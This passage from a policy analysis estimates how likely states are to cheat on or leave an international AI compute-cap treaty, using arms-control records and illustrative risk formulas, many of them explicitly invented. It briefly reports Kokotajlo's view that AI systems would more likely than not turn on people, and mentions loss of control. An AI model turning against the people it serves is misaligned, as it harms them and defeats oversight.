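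| Limits on who may buy chips | CoCom and controls on AI chips | Suppliers police firms and middlemen | None for AI chips |
| Promise to keep humans in military decisions | Moscow Treaty of 2002 | No inspections and vague terms | No number to check |

The compute cap is best compared to the first row if the cap is high and to the second row if it is low. The draft by Scher and his colleagues combines a low cap, a chip registry and limits on research, so it resembles both the chemical and the biological weapons treaties. A party might comply with one part and violate another, much as Russia treated New START and the INF Treaty differently.

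## Turning the record into a probability for an AI agreement

The probability for the compute cap depends on details that the example has left open. Suppose the limit is high and the cap binds six parties, including the United States and China, for ten years. These details are invented. We first estimate D, the chance that at least one party defects during those ten years by secretly training a model far above the limit, and then work out how much risk the agreement would remove.

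### From one year to ten, and from one party to six

A party with a 2% chance of defecting in any one year has a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, of defecting within ten years. This is slightly less than ten times 2% because a party can start defecting only once.

When the rate changes from year to year, one can add up the yearly rates and convert the total, H, into a probability with the formula 1 − e⁻ᴴ. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) does this for the risk of an AI catastrophe. A risk of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11%.

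The risks from several parties combine in the same way. If each party has a 5% chance of defecting over the life of an agreement, the chance that at least one defects is 10% for two parties, 23% for five and 64% for twenty.

### Which record to use

The table applies these conversions to the yearly rates of five groups of states.

| Reference class | Yearly rate per party | One party over ten years | At least one of six parties |
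|---|---|---|---|
| All NPT members | 0.16% | 2% | 9% |
| Nuclear-capable NPT members | 0.4–0.7% | 4–7% | 21–34% |
| Great powers under the Biological Weapons Convention | 0.4–0.9% | 4–9% | 21–42% |
| Washington and Moscow under their arms limits | 0.5–1% | 5–10% | 26–45% |
| States that declared chemical weapons | 1.5% | 14% | 60% |

The table uses yearly rates because the records cover different lengths of time. The NPT record covers an average of about 31 years of membership per state, and the record for the great powers under the biological weapons ban covers an average of about 46.

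The answer ranges from 9% to 60% depending on the class chosen. The first row's figure is too low for the compute cap, because most NPT members could not have built a bomb. The last row's is probably too high, because two of its three defectors, Libya and Syria, joined under heavy pressure, and nobody could force the United States or China to sign. The three middle rows are closer matches and give similar results, although the results in two of them largely reflect Moscow's conduct. A rate of 0.6% a year falls within all three ranges and gives a D of 30%.

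### When there are only two cases

In a small class, dividing the number of defectors by the number of parties can mislead. If none of ten parties had ever defected, the estimated rate would be zero, even though the next party could still defect. A common remedy is to estimate the chance that the next party will defect as (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2), where k is the number of defectors among n parties. This amounts to adding one imaginary defector and one imaginary complier, so ten clean records would give 1 ÷ 12, or about 8%.

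Adding one to the number of defectors and two to the number of members barely changes the defection rate for a large group. With nine defectors among 182 NPT members, the rate rises from 4.9% to 5.4%. With one defector among the five great powers under the biological weapons ban, it rises from 20% to 29%. For Washington and Moscow, with one defector out of two, it stays at 50%, or (1 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2), but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 99%. The pair's record is the most relevant one for a deal between two rivals, but the share of defectors in it rules out almost no probability.

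The rule also assumes that every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before any cases were seen, and with so little data, that assumption matters as much as the cases do. Someone who had first looked at the wider record might instead start from about 20%, the share of capable parties that defected across the treaties. Adding 0.4 of an imaginary defector and 1.6 imaginary compliers would give that starting point the same weight as the rule's own, and the estimate for one defector in two would fall from 50% to 35%.

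### Why parties do not decide independently

The 30% chance for six parties assumes that their decisions are independent. Kaplow's finding that each additional violator roughly doubles the odds that a member is seeking a bomb contradicts this. The timing of the programmes is also evidence against it. Five NPT members were developing a nuclear weapons capability in the 1970s, when the treaty was young and many governments doubted that it would work. In the 1990s no country anywhere started a weapons programme, the only such decade of the nuclear age. NPT members accumulated roughly 1,600 party-years in that decade, so at the average rate two or three of them should have started one, and the chance of none would have been about 8%. This is suggestive rather than conclusive, particularly because it singles out the best decade.

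Dependence between parties makes it less likely that at least one defects, but more likely that many do. Suppose there are twenty parties, and relations among them are equally likely to be good or bad. Each party has a 1% chance of defecting if relations are good and 9% if they are bad. These invented figures average 5%, as before. The chance that at least one party defects is 52%, compared with 64% if the parties decided independently, because defections are concentrated in the case where relations are bad. The chance that five or more defect is over five times as high as with independent decisions.

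For the compute cap, this means that the chance of a first defection may be somewhat lower than 30%, and that a first defection would make a second much more likely.

### How much risk the agreement removes

An agreement can be worth having even if somebody breaks it, and a well-kept agreement can achieve little if it limits the wrong thing. Estimating its value requires three further probabilities, all for the same catastrophe over the same period: p0 is the risk with no agreement, pc the risk if the parties keep one, and pd the risk if at least one of them defects. The risk removed is

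R = p0 − [(1 − D) × pc + D × pd].

The part in square brackets is the average risk with the agreement, weighted by how likely the parties are to keep it. The full estimate for the compute cap looks like this:

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Parties and duration | Six parties, ten years | Invented |
| Yearly chance that one party defects | 0.6% | Treaty records |
| D | 30% | Calculated |
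| p0, risk with no agreement | 10% | Invented |
| pc, risk if the parties keep the agreement | 2% | Invented |
| pd, risk if a party defects | 8% | Invented |
| R, risk removed | 6.2 percentage points | Calculated |

If D were 60% instead of 30%, the agreement would still remove 4.4 points. Doubling the chance of defection reduces the benefit by less than a third because, with these numbers, even a broken agreement leaves the world slightly safer than no agreement.

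That changes if a secret project is more dangerous than an open race. With a pd of 12%, the agreement removes 5 points when D is 30% and 2 points when D is 60%, and it does harm once D exceeds 80%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gives one reason to take this possibility seriously in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox published. He points out that chips keep accumulating while an agreement limits their use. If the deal then collapsed, the race would resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power and move faster than it would have without the deal. His group therefore wants data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if the deal breaks down. A secret project may also take fewer precautions than an open one, since outsiders can't inspect its work.

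The three risks are much harder to estimate than D, and published values differ enormously. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the risk of losing control of AI as low under an international halt, medium if countries hold one another back by threatening sabotage, and high if the United States races ahead or companies carry on as now. So p0 depends on which of these would happen without an agreement. Barnett and Scher work for an institute that favours a halt, but they accept that a halt carries a medium risk of locking in bad values or an authoritarian regime. A formula with only one catastrophe omits that risk.

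Kokotajlo thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even with the deal his group recommends. On those figures, the deal would lower the risk by at least 35 percentage points. The 15% presumably already includes the risk of cheating, so it corresponds to the whole expression in square brackets, not to pc.

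In Gan's model, one assumption changes the risk of catastrophe by more than any plausible error in D would. The model has a leading country and a rival six months behind. If both race, the risk is 80%. If both pause for 24 months and continue safety research, the risk is 7%, assuming that the danger ends everywhere once the first country has safely finished developing its most advanced AI. If the other country's project remains dangerous after that, the risk is 79%.

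### Cheating caught in time

D covers two cases, and pd is an average of their risks. In the first, the other parties discover a secret training run early enough to respond before the violator gains an advantage. In the second, they discover it too late or never. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk is 5% in the first case and 11% in the second, and that the two cases are equally likely. The average is then the 8% used above.

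| Share of cheating caught in time | Risk removed if D is 30% | Risk removed if D is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.9 points | 5.8 points |
| 50% | 6.2 points | 4.4 points |
| 10% | 5.5 points | 3.0 points |

Monitors would have to be much faster than those of the past to catch half of all cheats in time, and monitoring declared sites well would not be enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a government that wants to hide a violation will choose the route on which it is least likely to be caught, so the system's detection rate is only about that of its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations in declared data centres but only 30% of those in secret ones, the rate to use is 30%.

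*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) combines the two parts for secret nuclear programmes by multiplying the rate at which states attempt a breakout by the chance that each attempt escapes detection, then adding up the results over time. It uses a detection rate of about 90%, taken from the IAEA's target for significant diversions of nuclear material. If each of the compute cap's six parties had a 0.6% chance of attempting to defect each year, 90% detection would leave about a 4% chance of an undetected defection in ten years, and 30% detection would leave a 22% chance. The 22% figure is the safer guide to secret sites, because the IAEA's target is for material that inspectors already monitor.

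Detection also affects D, because a government that expects to be caught is less likely to try. Gan models how likely detection must be to deter a country that values keeping the agreement at 2.5, a successful secret breakout at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. If a rival catches the country cheating in time, the rival restarts its own programme and both end up in the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or 32%. Fairly weak monitoring can therefore deter a government that has a lot to lose. But with a 32% chance of being caught, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

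The values are illustrative, and Gan says that some of the assumptions behind them lack evidence. If a successful breakout were worth 5 instead of 3.2, the required chance of detection would be 63%. Many people expect superintelligence to be worth far more, which would raise the figure further. Monitoring also costs money, and even the most monitoring that both countries would pay for in Gan's example would catch only 49% of breakouts within the 12 months that the leader has to respond.

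That response time shrinks as well. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a rival that breaks out after two years catches up with the leader in less than six months. In the example, deterrence becomes too expensive after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible. If this is right, the chance of defection should rise over the ten years of the compute cap. A yearly rate that rose steadily from 0.3% to 1.2%, for instance, would give a D of 36%. But many past treaty defectors were already cheating when they joined, so a careful estimate would allow for a high risk at the start and another later on.

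Catching a cheat does not necessarily make the world safer, either. In Gan's game, the risk of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances alone and 40% if both race. Early detection keeps the honest country from falling behind, but it restarts the race and so doubles the risk of catastrophe. For my invented 5% and 11%, I assumed instead that the violator backs down when its rivals find out.

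 Moscow did back down over the Krasnoyarsk radar, but not over the 9M729 missile.

### Adding withdrawal

D excludes open withdrawal, which the history of arms limits suggests is at least as likely as cheating. Friedman objects to the AI Futures Project's plan partly because monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule but gives neither state a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a sympathetic account of the same plan, accepts that a deal may not last. It cites the end of New START and the short life of the Iran nuclear deal, and concludes that the parties should try to get what they want from an AI agreement within a decade or two.

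Withdrawal needs its own term in the formula. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a major party leaves lawfully and that the risk of catastrophe afterwards is 9%. With D still at 30%, the chance that the parties keep the agreement for the full ten years is 50%. The average risk is then 0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.2 × 9% = 5.2%, so the agreement lowers the risk by 4.8 percentage points instead of 6.2.

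### Ranges with and without verification

The evidence supports a wide range for D, and a different one for each kind of design:

| Design of the compute cap | Yearly rate per party | D over ten years | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 0.3–1.2% | 15–50% | 30% |
| Unverified | 0.9–3% | 40–85% | 60% |

"Verified" means that the parties register their chips, inspectors can visit undeclared sites, and the limit is high enough that breaking it takes a large data centre. The middle estimate uses the 0.6% from the treaty records. The low end halves that rate because large data centres are easier to see than the laboratories and workshops where most past defectors worked, and because a high limit lets the parties do a lot without breaking it. The high end doubles it because some past cheating remains hidden, many past members never wanted the banned weapon, and states may want superintelligence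 more than they wanted a bomb. The halving and doubling are judgements and do not come from any dataset.

The range of defection rates for an unverified cap is based on the great powers' record under the Biological Weapons Convention, the one global ban without inspectors. Counting both the Soviet Union and China as defectors gives a rate of 0.9% a year, the low end. If 60% of such defections have come to light, which is the middle estimate, the true rate is 1.5% a year. If only 30% have, it is 3%, the high end. With the invented risks used above, a 1.5% defection rate and only 10% of cheating caught in time, an unverified cap would lower the risk by 3 points, about half as much as a verified one.

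The two ranges overlap, so the record does not prove that verification would reduce cheating by any particular amount. The probability of cheating on a low cap, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, belongs in the upper half of the verified range or above it, because a few hundred chips would be enough to exceed the cap.

A cap signed soon might in practice be closer to the second row. IFP, a Washington think tank, was still recommending in 2026 that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. Astral Codex Ten expects the necessary monitoring technology to take a year or two to develop, and Friedman notes that many of the systems the plan depends on do not exist yet.

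### What forecasters have published

The closest published forecasts address related questions and don't estimate D. Rodriguez and Cox report that the AI Futures Project puts the chance of its deal, or something like it, happening at 5% to 20%. This is the probability that governments reach an agreement, not that they keep it, and it matters to anyone deciding whether to campaign for one. If an agreement would remove 6.2 points of risk and has a 5% to 20% chance of happening, the expected reduction is between 0.3 and 1.2 points. A campaign can be credited only with the part of that reduction it causes.

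The group's other forecast gives a covert project, once started, a less than 10% chance of both staying hidden and winning. If D is 30%, the chance that a covert project will be started, stay hidden and win would be below 3%.

The agreement behind that forecast is designed so that D matters little. Astral Codex Ten describes it as an agreement that is supposed to work even if each side cheats as much as it can. Monitors would trace about 98.5% of existing chips, and the plan assumes the other 1.5% are being used to train a dangerous military AI. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A delay that long brings pd close to pc. If pd were 3% instead of 8%, raising D from 30% to 60% would reduce the benefit only from 7.7 points to 7.4.

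This is a better aim than finding parties that never cheat, but it works only if the 1.5% is right and better algorithms don't reach the hidden project. One of the AI Futures Project's readers described the plan as a way to gain several years for safety research, "knowing China will cheat at the margins and eventually leave". On that view, the deal could be worthwhile even if D were close to 100%, as long as the cheating stayed marginal.

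### Is this false precision?

Three of the inputs to a result such as 6.2 points are invented and the fourth depends on a handful of cases, but readers may forget this and take the number for a measurement. Using a single D also reduces defection to yes or no, a weakness Aarne and Petrie acknowledge in their own model of an AI agreement. Real conduct ranges from refusing one inspection, through private research into defeating the monitoring hardware, to training an illegal model in a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie suspect that a more detailed model would not overturn their main findings, but how governments handle the doubtful cases could decide whether an agreement survives.

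The objection is right that the result isn't accurate to a decimal place. Nobody can tell a D of 30% from one of 35%, and with the numbers above, that difference changes the result by only 0.3 points. The objection is less convincing as a reason to avoid numbers altogether. Saying that states "usually" keep their agreements is also an estimate, but others can't check it or see which cases it is based on.

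Often a decision does not need a precise D anyway. It is enough to know whether D is above or below the level at which the agreement starts to do harm, which is (p0 − pc) ÷ (pd − pc). With p0 at 10% and pc at 2%, as before:

| Risk if a party defects (pd) | The agreement does harm if D exceeds |
|---|---|
| 8% | Never |
| 12% | 80% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 29% |

A verified cap passes this test in the first two rows for every D in its range. In the third row, whether it passes depends on where D falls in the range, and in the fourth, even the middle estimate of D is slightly too high to pass. So someone who thinks a secret project would be only a little more dangerous than an open race doesn't need to settle whether D is 20% or 40%. Someone who thinks it would be three times as dangerous needs a much better estimate of D, or a design that catches cheating sooner.

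Estimating a probability also makes it easier to respond sensibly to new evidence. Suppose the other parties think there is a 5% chance that a member is cheating, and that member then refuses an inspection. If a cheater is three times as likely to refuse as an honest member, the chance rises to about 14%. Both inputs are invented, but the calculation shows why a single refusal would justify a closer look but not yet restarting the AI race.
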